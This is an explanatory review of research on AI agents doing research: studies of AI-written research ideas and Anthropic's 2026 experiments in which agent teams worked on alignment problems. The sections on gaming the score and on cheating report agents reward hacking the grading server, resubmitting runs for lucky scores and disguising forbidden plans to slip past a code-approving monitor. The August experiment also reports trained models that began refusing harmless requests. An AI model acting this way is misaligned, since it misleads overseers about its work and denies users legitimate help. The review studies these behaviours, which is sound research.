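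No human expert could grade 100,000 plans, so the real aim was to get the same improvement from far less feedback. Ye and Benton used a second copy of Haiku as a cheap grader and trained the planner to score well with it. Eventually the planner began to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and Opus rated its plans lower even as the Haiku grader's scores rose. They then collected new reports from Opus, used them to improve the Haiku grader, and continued training.

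They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (best score − starting score)*.

Here the bottom of the fraction is the 18 points that Haiku gained when it trained on Opus's scores directly.

| Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Cheap grader with its original instructions | 39% |
| Cheap grader with a rubric based on Opus's reports | about 35% |
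| Better instructions for the planner, without training it | 25% |
| Cheap grader fine-tuned on Opus's full reports | 100% |

The last method needed about a tenth as many Opus reports as direct training. In a parallel experiment on short stories with a smaller model, a grader that learned only from the scores was much easier to exploit than one that learned from the full reports, so the written explanations seem to matter.

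The second and last rows are the useful ones to compare for the curation proposal. Both use written expert judgements. Giving the grader a rubric condensed from those judgements worked no better than its original instructions, while training it on the judgements themselves closed the whole gap. At least for a model of Haiku's strength, detailed expert feedback was more useful as training data than as a document to read. Ye and Benton didn't test whether giving the planner related papers would have improved its plans.

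All the gains are based on Opus 4.5's judgments of the plans, which may differ from a good researcher's. Even the best model that Baig and colleagues tested often disagreed with researchers about safety proposals, though judging a detailed plan may be easier than choosing between projects. An expert could resolve much of this uncertainty by comparing plans from before and after training without knowing which were which. Running some plans from each group would be a stronger check, and it seems feasible because each plan should take only about a week.

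## Are AI-generated research ideas any good once they are examined and tried?

The surest way to test an AI system's research plans is to carry some of them out. A Stanford group did this in two linked studies in natural language processing (how computers handle language). Researchers first rated written ideas from people and from an AI agent. Other researchers then spent about 100 hours each turning a sample of the ideas into finished projects.

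### Ideas on paper

The first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 104 researchers. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, so 24 did both. Each idea had to propose a new way of prompting language models, on one of seven topics such as bias, coding or safety. The writers had ten days and received $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas.

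The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the agent collected up to 120 papers from an academic database and ranked them. It then wrote 4,000 short ideas, and for each one it was given the titles and abstracts of ten top-ranked papers. It discarded near-duplicates, expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs.

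Reviewers did not know whether a proposal came from an AI or a human. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that was significant in all three statistical analyses. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), which was significant in two of the three. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent's ideas scored a little higher still when Si chose the best ones by hand.

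The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most of the writers (37 of 49) thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The review scores were also noisy, since reviewers agreed with each other only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but very weakly with feasibility (0.10), so an idea that is hard to carry out might still get a high score.

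### After 100 hours of work

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, chosen at random within topics they preferred. The agent had written 24 of the ideas and people had written 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper on the results, and 58 reviewers, who again did not know whether an idea came from the agent or a person, wrote 181 reviews.

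| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Overall quality scores fell by 0.63 points for the human ideas and 1.98 for the AI ideas. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead and finished behind on every measure, but the final differences are not significant when each idea counts once. The study therefore establishes that the AI ideas' ratings on paper were too high, but not that the human ideas were better.

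The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the trial, they could only guess whether a method would work, and some scored it on the assumption that it would. Afterwards, almost all of them looked at the results. One complained that an elaborate AI-proposed method for empathetic replies did not clearly beat a simple prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned before the trial.

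Some of the fall may have other causes. Six AI ideas called for native speakers or other people to judge a model's output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Removing those six ideas left the conclusions unchanged. People with AI ideas also worked fewer hours on average than those with human ideas (94 against 113), although reviewers rated the two groups' code as equally good. The AI ideas in the trial had also scored somewhat above the average AI idea in the first study, so a small drop was likely by chance alone.

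Some of the AI ideas scored well. Si and colleagues published eight randomly selected projects in full, including two AI ideas for making models more robust to attack. Those two AI ideas scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, above the average of 3.97 for human ideas.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in June 2024, and the leading models are now several generations newer, so these scores are a poor guide to the ideas AI systems produce today. The finding about reviewers should stay relevant for longer. In most cases, scores before the trial were only weakly related to scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that seemed most exciting on paper tended to be *less* exciting once someone tried them.

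### Old ideas in new words

The agent had access to relevant papers, and reviewers considered its ideas novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, checked whether they were. They asked 13 experts in language processing to examine 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals from the Stanford agent, four proposals the Stanford group had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. They told the experts to assume that a document copied earlier work and to look for the source.

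A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two existing papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the supposed sources and adjusted the scores to fit their replies. The researchers confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% with the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the researchers. Confirmed cases were more common among the published examples (5 of 14) than among the new proposals (7 of 36).

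One of those examples was a proposal to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method but called the graph a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in the 2024 study had missed this and given the proposal an average overall score of 6, above the average of 4.85 for AI-generated ideas.

The experts may have been too suspicious, since in four cases the people who wrote the source lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger limitation is that Gupta and Pruthi did not have anyone search human proposals as thoroughly, so we don't know how often people do the same thing. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea was not new, and those reviews covered human ideas as well.

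### Why the agent missed its own sources

The Stanford agent checked for such duplicates by writing search queries, gathering up to 100 papers and comparing the proposal with the ten most similar. This check removed only about 1% of the proposals.

To find out where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 papers as proposals that disguised their origin. They then measured how often two models could detect the copying with different amounts of help:

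| Help given to the model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Nothing | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Detection takes two steps, so its probability is

*P(detected) = P(source found) × P(match recognised, given that the source is found)*.

If the models recognise a match equally well in the first two conditions, dividing the second row by the first gives the chance that the search found the source. That chance is about 58% for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Recognising the match was the easier step, but every proposal in this test was a copy, so the test doesn't show how often the models would mistake an original proposal for a copy. Neither Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, nor OpenScholar, the retrieval system described earlier, detected any of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi tried on them.

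The models failed to use literature that was available. The sources were published papers, and the models could usually identify the match once they had the right paper. The most likely obstacle was vocabulary, because a search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to return a paper about adjacency matrices. Indexing papers by what their methods do could remove much of this problem.

Alignment would be a good field to try this in, because an agent could scan Corm's database of paper summaries instead of guessing the right search terms. The agent would still need to try to get the answer right. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written paper reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

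### How many hints does a model need?

An agent could avoid repeating any old idea and still never reach the ones that researchers will publish next. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured how much help a model needs to arrive at the main idea of a paper it has not seen. They did not test whether researchers later adopt a model's own ideas.

Their method resembles the game of Twenty Questions. The model asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden paper and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, the guide, knows the paper's main idea and picks an answer. If the first model had given that answer probability *p*, the hint costs

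*−log₂ p* bits.

In an example from Wen, Ma and Liang, the hidden idea is ResNet, a well-known design for neural networks. The model generates a question about which field the paper belongs to and gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which takes 1.74 bits to specify. The model reaches the idea after two more answers, which bring the total to 7.38 bits.

The total cost, *K*, also says something about what the model could do alone. Without a guide, it could pick each answer at random according to its own probabilities. It would then happen to pick the guide's answers with probability 2^(−*K*), so

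*P(reaching the idea without hints) ≥ 2^(−K)*.

A figure of 7.38 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 167. The true probability may be higher, because other sequences of answers could lead to the same idea. The full calculation adds more bits if the judge, another language model, accepts the final idea only some of the time.

The 87 hidden papers had each topped a popular daily list of AI papers on the website Hugging Face between May and early September 2026. Wen, Ma and Liang dropped any paper that one of the models could largely describe from its title. To succeed, a model had to recover what the paper was about and how its central method worked. The median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, an open model.

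A figure of 69.9 bits guarantees only that the model has at least about a one in 10²¹ chance of arriving at one particular paper out of a vast number of possible ones. A model can have good ideas without ever having the one in that paper. Without a figure for human researchers, it is hard to say whether 70 bits is a lot.

The kinds of hints the models needed are more informative. In Opus 5's successful runs, identifying the field and the type of contribution took 15 of the 72 bits on average, while finding missing keywords took 44. For about a fifth of the keywords, none of the model's suggested phrases was right, and it needed the first letters as a clue. So the models mostly lacked a concept, as they did with inoculation prompting in Roytburg's test.

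The models had no tool for searching the literature, and a search might have turned up some of those concepts. An experimenter could use the method to measure this directly, by giving a model a curated set of papers and counting how many bits the papers save. Each bit saved doubles the model's guaranteed chance of reaching the idea.

Better training can reduce the number of bits a model needs to find the right research direction. On a separate set of 40 papers, GLM 5.2 needed a median of 100.6 bits and GLM 5.3 needed 53.4, although both started from the same base model. Wen, Ma and Liang do not separate alignment papers from the others in their main results, so the study has no figure for alignment.

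### Proposals for alignment research

For alignment itself, the most useful evidence comes from the proposals that Baig and colleagues created for TASTE, their benchmark of research judgement. They produced them in four steps:

1. They collected 93 human-written proposals for a four-month Anthropic research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards from these to questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own.
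2. For each question, Opus wrote 80 proposals, in 20 runs of four. In 15 of the runs it also received summaries of relevant safety papers, with advice to pay attention to their limitations. The summaries varied from run to run to make the proposals more diverse.
3. A grader, also Opus, kept the best proposal from each run and scored it by its similarity to the closest human-written one. An AI agent then chose three per question, with some human feedback.
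4. Opus expanded and then shortened each proposal ten times, and a model picked the best version.

Selecting for similarity to human proposals made the results better, in the team's judgement, but less novel. This method would be of little use on a subject where nobody has yet written good proposals. Baig and colleagues also report no comparison of runs with and without the extra summaries, which would have been a small test of whether supplying literature helps.

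On the researchers' five-point scale, a 3 meant an idea at the level of a research fellow. Of the 1,071 scores given before or after discussion, 51% were 3 or higher, 14% were 4 or 5, and only 20 were 5. The instructions made it fairly obvious that a model had written the proposals, which may have lowered the scores.

In a further round, researchers compared these proposals with reworded human ones and with proposals that Opus wrote without the elaborate process. They preferred these proposals about half the time in both comparisons. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so these results are probably mostly noise.

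Baig and colleagues also describe a small blind trial from December 2025. They used a different system to generate 40 proposals on AI control, the study of how to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. They picked the best two, lightly edited their style and entered them in the first round of selection for the fellowship. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the selectors did not know that any came from a model.

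One proposal was to test whether changing the format of a model's reasoning, such as by breaking a question into parts, makes that reasoning a more faithful account of how the model reaches its answer. It came last. The other was to find out whether an AI agent could hide bad behaviour from a second model that summarises the agent's reasoning for human overseers. It came 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that a model had written either proposal.

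A middling rank among proposals by professional researchers is quite impressive, but it is only one result out of two, and people had first chosen the best of 40. Baig and colleagues think such a process can produce proposals that researchers consider comparable to human ones after reading them for up to half an hour. They attribute this partly to real ability and partly to the limits of a quick review. The Stanford results support the second explanation, since reviewers there rated AI ideas too highly until they saw the results of trying them.

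### Which weaknesses could better literature remove?

Duplication is the clearest case. Models recognised about 89% of disguised copies when they had the source paper, so an agent that reliably found the right paper could discard most of its ideas that copy earlier work.

Reviewers found that some of the Stanford agent's proposals used unsuitable datasets, left out obvious comparisons or seemed unaware of what others had already tried. Better documents could also help with all three faults, for example a short guide to a subfield's standard datasets, strongest existing methods and known failed approaches.

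Giving the agent more papers probably would not have made its ideas more varied. Only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct, even though it received a random selection of papers each time and a list of its earlier ideas. Newer models may repeat themselves less, but that improvement would come from the model rather than from more papers.

The literature helps least with ideas that fail when someone tries them. In the Stanford trial, the AI ideas' scores fell by 1.05 points for novelty and 1.88 for effectiveness, so even a perfect check for earlier work would not have fixed the larger drop, in effectiveness. No paper can report whether an untried method works. But studies of predicting research outcomes found that records of past experiments, including failures, can improve a model's forecasts, and an agent could use such forecasts to drop some weak ideas early.

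Knowledge of the field may also help people propose ideas that work. According to Si and colleagues, the human ideas were generally more grounded in existing research and practical considerations, and their effectiveness scores barely fell when they were tried. But the AI agent had also read relevant papers, and its ideas' scores fell much more.

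## What happened when agents were given whole alignment problems?

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which teams of agents worked on alignment problems for days with almost no human help. The agents chose their own ideas, wrote the code, trained models and used the results to decide what to try next. In both experiments the agents' best methods scored well above those of human researchers, though neither comparison was like for like.

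### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems understand better than their trainers do. Some of the trainers' corrections will be wrong, and a system that learns to imitate its trainers will copy their mistakes too. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now, called weak-to-strong supervision, by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers try to get the stronger model to do better than the weak one.

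In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher and student were both small open Qwen models, and the student was eight times as large as the teacher. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better.

The measure of success was *performance gap recovered* (PGR). If *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *C* is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels, and *S* is the accuracy it reaches with only the teacher's labels, then

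*PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)*.

Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A method that gets it to 64% has a PGR of 0.2, which is about what most existing methods achieved.

The team consisted of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and started from a different, loosely worded research direction. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and their code to a common store. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent could test a method only by sending its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked.

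### 0.97 against 0.23

Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had several advantages. They could invent new methods and start from the people's code, while the people adapted existing methods. The agents also worked for a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week. So the result mostly shows what $18,000 of agent time can achieve when a server grades every attempt, and is weaker evidence about whether an agent's typical idea is better than a person's.

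Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns in the student's internal representations, and reached 0.75. A more elaborate method combined 16 trained copies of the student, favouring versions that gave the same answer when the two replies were swapped, and reached 0.93. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They could still understand all the methods, and could check them much faster than they could have invented them.

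### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. It was measured on examples that were new to the student, but the agents had received scores on those examples throughout the search, so they could keep whatever happened to score well.

Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They could adjust numerical settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved on code. The runner-up had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

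Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, but the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. The method depends on the base model having fairly clear preferences between replies, and Sonnet 4's base model showed only weak ones. The researchers suspect they drew out those preferences badly, because they only asked the model to choose A or B, without letting it reason first.

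Accounts of this failure differ on which method was tested. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, but the technical report identifies it as a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. If the technical report is right, nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method on a production model, and the trial is good evidence that one promising method did not transfer but weak evidence about the others.

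### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, meaning they found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, and had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also sorted solutions by which language model seemed to have written them, because some models were right more often. Other agents trained the same method many times and kept the result that happened to score highest, or worked out hidden labels from small changes in the score the server returned.

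None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions hardly helped, because the agents rationed them and used the same tricks. The limit worked only when it was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, so reward hacking does not explain the 0.97 result. But the usual safeguard, testing on harder examples of the same task, would have missed some of the shortcuts because they also worked on the harder mathematics and code examples. The main experiment therefore used the chat task, which was more resistant to shortcuts. For the same reason, the tests on entirely different tasks are especially important.

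### Ten alignment failures

In the second experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to repair faults in existing models. They published the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later retitled it *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of failure that already had public benchmarks and, for each, a small open model with plenty of room to improve.

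Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure, after other agents had compiled a survey of earlier research. Each copy repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

1. It reads the survey, its notes and the other agents' results, and picks a method to try.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method. The paper contains no results and can't change later, so the agent cannot invent a new rationale once it sees the score.
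3. Two monitors, also language models, read the code. One rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from a stronger model. The other checks that the code does what the paper describes.
4. The program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others to read.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks for scoring. For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

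*closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)*.

It then combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Here is an invented example with three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.125 |

The ordinary average of the last column is 0.475, but the geometric mean is ∛(0.80 × 0.50 × 0.125), or about 0.37. If benchmark C had stayed at 0.20, the geometric mean would have been zero, regardless of the gains on A and B. An agent therefore has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero, which is harder with a trick that suits only one.

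The agents found a method with a positive score for each of the ten failures, usually after 150 to 220 attempts. The figures below come from the August version.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
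| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
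| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Did the models really behave better?

A model might score higher only because it has learned to do well on benchmarks, so the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The hidden benchmark for deception, for example, gave the model a different kind of incentive to lie. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

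The researchers also used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The agents' methods made the models safer for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. Petri is a more independent test than the hidden benchmark, because the researchers had used the benchmark to choose which of the top methods to audit.

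Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the training made the model worse. Three teams that each worked against a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no progress on the benchmarks they never saw.

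Even with several benchmarks, the score was only a rough guide to behaviour. In the Petri audit for deception, where lower ratings are safer, the untrained model had a rating of 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. On prompt injection, the winning method did slightly better than the mid-ranked one. The researchers compared the methods on only these two failures, so the benefit of a long search remains uncertain.

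In a further experiment, teams of 12 agents spent a week on each of two much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and tried to fix ten failures at once. This time the score came from the Petri audit. On the 32-billion model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another method scored 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Nearly all the rejections in both runs involved this problem. A model that refuses more often looks safer on every kind of failure, so without a specific check for excessive refusals, the agents would have achieved a much better score by making the model less helpful.

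### Side effects and a change of title

The main experiment also checked whether each method damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the untrained model's. With a few hundred questions per test, a method could lower a score by up to about 11 to 13 points without being rejected.

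The winning methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method for reward hacking, which had the best safety score in the table, also lowered its model's mathematics score by 10 points. Each drop was within the margin of error on its own, but chance is very unlikely to explain why instruction following fell in all ten cases.

The current version of the paper makes more careful claims than the August version. Its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. The abstract now says capability is "largely" preserved and calls the human researchers' methods "one-shot". The paper also refers to "pre-specified benchmarks" instead of an "objective benchmark". These changes fit the evidence better, since people choose the benchmarks and a language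 model grades some of the answers.

### Thirty human ideas

For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas. The researchers turned each idea into code, used it to train the target model three times, and scored the idea the same way as the agents' methods.

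The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best of seven human ideas closed 10% of the gap, and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. On deception, Anthropic reports that six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, and that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best of those ideas.

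The people never saw a score, which put them at a severe disadvantage to the agents. An idea that improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged scored zero, and an agent could see that result and try again. No human idea earned a positive score on reward hacking, social bias or power seeking. The power-seeking idea improved safety but failed the capability check, a problem that a second attempt might have fixed.

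The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical measurement error of 3 points, the top one would appear about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size could matter for sycophancy, where the gap between agents and people was 14 points, but it can't account for the 57-point gap on jailbreaks. The methods also succeeded in tests that the agents never saw, which suggests that luck played little part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and interpret the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

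The agents and the human researcher cost roughly the same. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour cost $1,200. A team of agents could try well over a hundred ideas for about what it cost to have a person try one.

The agents' ideas were sometimes very similar to the human ones. The best human idea on deception was to train the model to answer under pressure the way it answers without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents' winning method took the same basic approach, but added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement planted in the prompt was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything it read. Language models also rated the agents' and human ideas as similarly novel.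 On sycophancy, they gave the agents' winner 39 out of 100 and the human ideas 36.

### Repairing an early version of Claude

The most striking result comes from a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was close to Anthropic's best model at the time. It had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model by one general capability index, to fix all ten failures together. To limit the resources each attempt used, they let it change only the training data, not the training method.

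In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best dataset closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset contained about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

That comparison favors the agent. Anthropic's full alignment training has to address many problems outside the ten, such as political bias, while Sonnet 5 could focus entirely on the ten being measured. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing directly for the Petri score, whereas Petri had served as an independent test in the main experiment. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that models go through on other tasks.

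Even so, this is better evidence of practical value than the April trial, in which people took a method that had worked on tiny models and hoped it would carry over to Sonnet 4. The agent in August worked directly on the large model, so its method did not have to transfer. If this approach holds up in broader tests, a company could use one model to do part of the alignment work on the next.

### Cheating in the August experiment

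After each run, Chen and colleagues had a language model check everything the agents had written, including their reasoning, for cheating. Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

In 26 of these cases, the agent trained or submitted the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the monitor that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one case, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

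The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. One agent openly described its repeated submissions as a lottery. The agents here were not trying very hard to hide their cheating, and a future model that reasons less openly could evade the monitor.

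The low figure is still encouraging, given that agents kept finding new loopholes in April. Wen and colleagues gave no rate for the April experiment, so the two experiments can't be compared directly. Several of the April tricks would also have been difficult in August, because agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers and never received the test questions.

### Similar experiments elsewhere

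Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either experiment, although the code for both is public. A replication would be valuable because Anthropic ran the experiments and also sells the model that did the work. Other groups have run similar loops outside alignment, and their results broadly agree.

Agents can usually improve a score. *Automating ML for Science* (October 2026) tested agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, and on each one at least one agent beat the published baseline, with gains ranging from 1.1% to 64.4%. The paper describes the work as "auto-engineering, not auto-research". For example, on a task of finding cones in images of Mars, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly doubled the score by replacing an old object detector with another existing one that suited the task better. Many of the August agents' methods were similarly close to published ones. *Beyond Final Scores*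 (2026) found that agents on long research tasks sometimes produced competitive solutions, but not consistently, and that real innovation was rare.

Agents also differ in how readily they game a score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) put two leading agents in the same loop on recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its methods general even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the examples it was scored on. The memorising stopped when the experimenters told the agents that a separate hidden set existed. If this holds for alignment tasks, announcing a hidden test, as Chen and colleagues did in their instructions, may prevent some cheating.

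*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) is less reassuring about both experiments' main conclusions. It found that people were still pivotal in research on creating benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas, and that current agents were not good enough at finding hacks. The finding about people does not contradict the August result, because designing a benchmark is a different job from raising a score on one. The finding about hacks is a reason to be cautious about any language model's count of cheating.

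### Problems without an automatic score

Both experiments used what Wen and colleagues call outcome-gradable tasks, in which a program can measure success, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas and learn from each failure within hours. Anthropic chose the April problem partly for this reason and warns that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

Researchers can calculate PGR for weak-to-strong supervision only if they know the correct labels. People supervising a system that understood a task better than they did would not have those labels, so they could not tell whether a method had recovered 97% of the gap. Anthropic hopes a method that works well across many tasks with known answers could help train models to judge tasks without them, such as assessing how well someone has planned a research project. The drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on code suggests that the April methods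 are not yet general enough for that.

Other problems have no score because nobody has seen the failure yet, or because it happens too rarely to measure. An agent told to reduce deception can measure its progress on existing benchmarks for lying under pressure, but those benchmarks won't cover a kind of failure that first appears in the next model. Some failures may also appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, and an agent could test very few ideas if each test took that long. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict new failures and to forecast which methods will work, so that agents need fewer long experiments.

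Explanations are also difficult to score. For example, an agent could easily run experiments on why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave so widely, but no program can grade whether the resulting explanation is right. The same is true of finding out what a model knows about events that its users can't see.

The hardest case may be the final decision about whether a new model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Its end product is a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. People can check a weather forecaster's probabilities against the weather on many days, but they have no comparable record of models known to be scheming or honest. They would have to judge the agents' evidence and reasoning themselves,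 and any error they missed would end up in the estimate.

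## Does supplying better literature improve the research?

The agents in Anthropic's August experiment had a survey of earlier research, a forum for sharing results, and web access. Chen and colleagues tried to find out how much each mattered by repeating one search with parts of the set-up removed. This seems to be the only published ablation of literature in automated alignment research.

### Removing the survey, the forum and the web

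The agents' task was to reduce sycophancy in a small model. The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that their best acceptable method closed within the first 150 attempts.

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, forum and web | 23.3% |
| Survey and web | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

Chen and colleagues report that removing the survey from a team without web access lowered its score by nearly nine points, from 29.4% to 20.7%. But the full system, which had both the survey and web access, scored 23.3%, only 2.6 points more than the team with neither.

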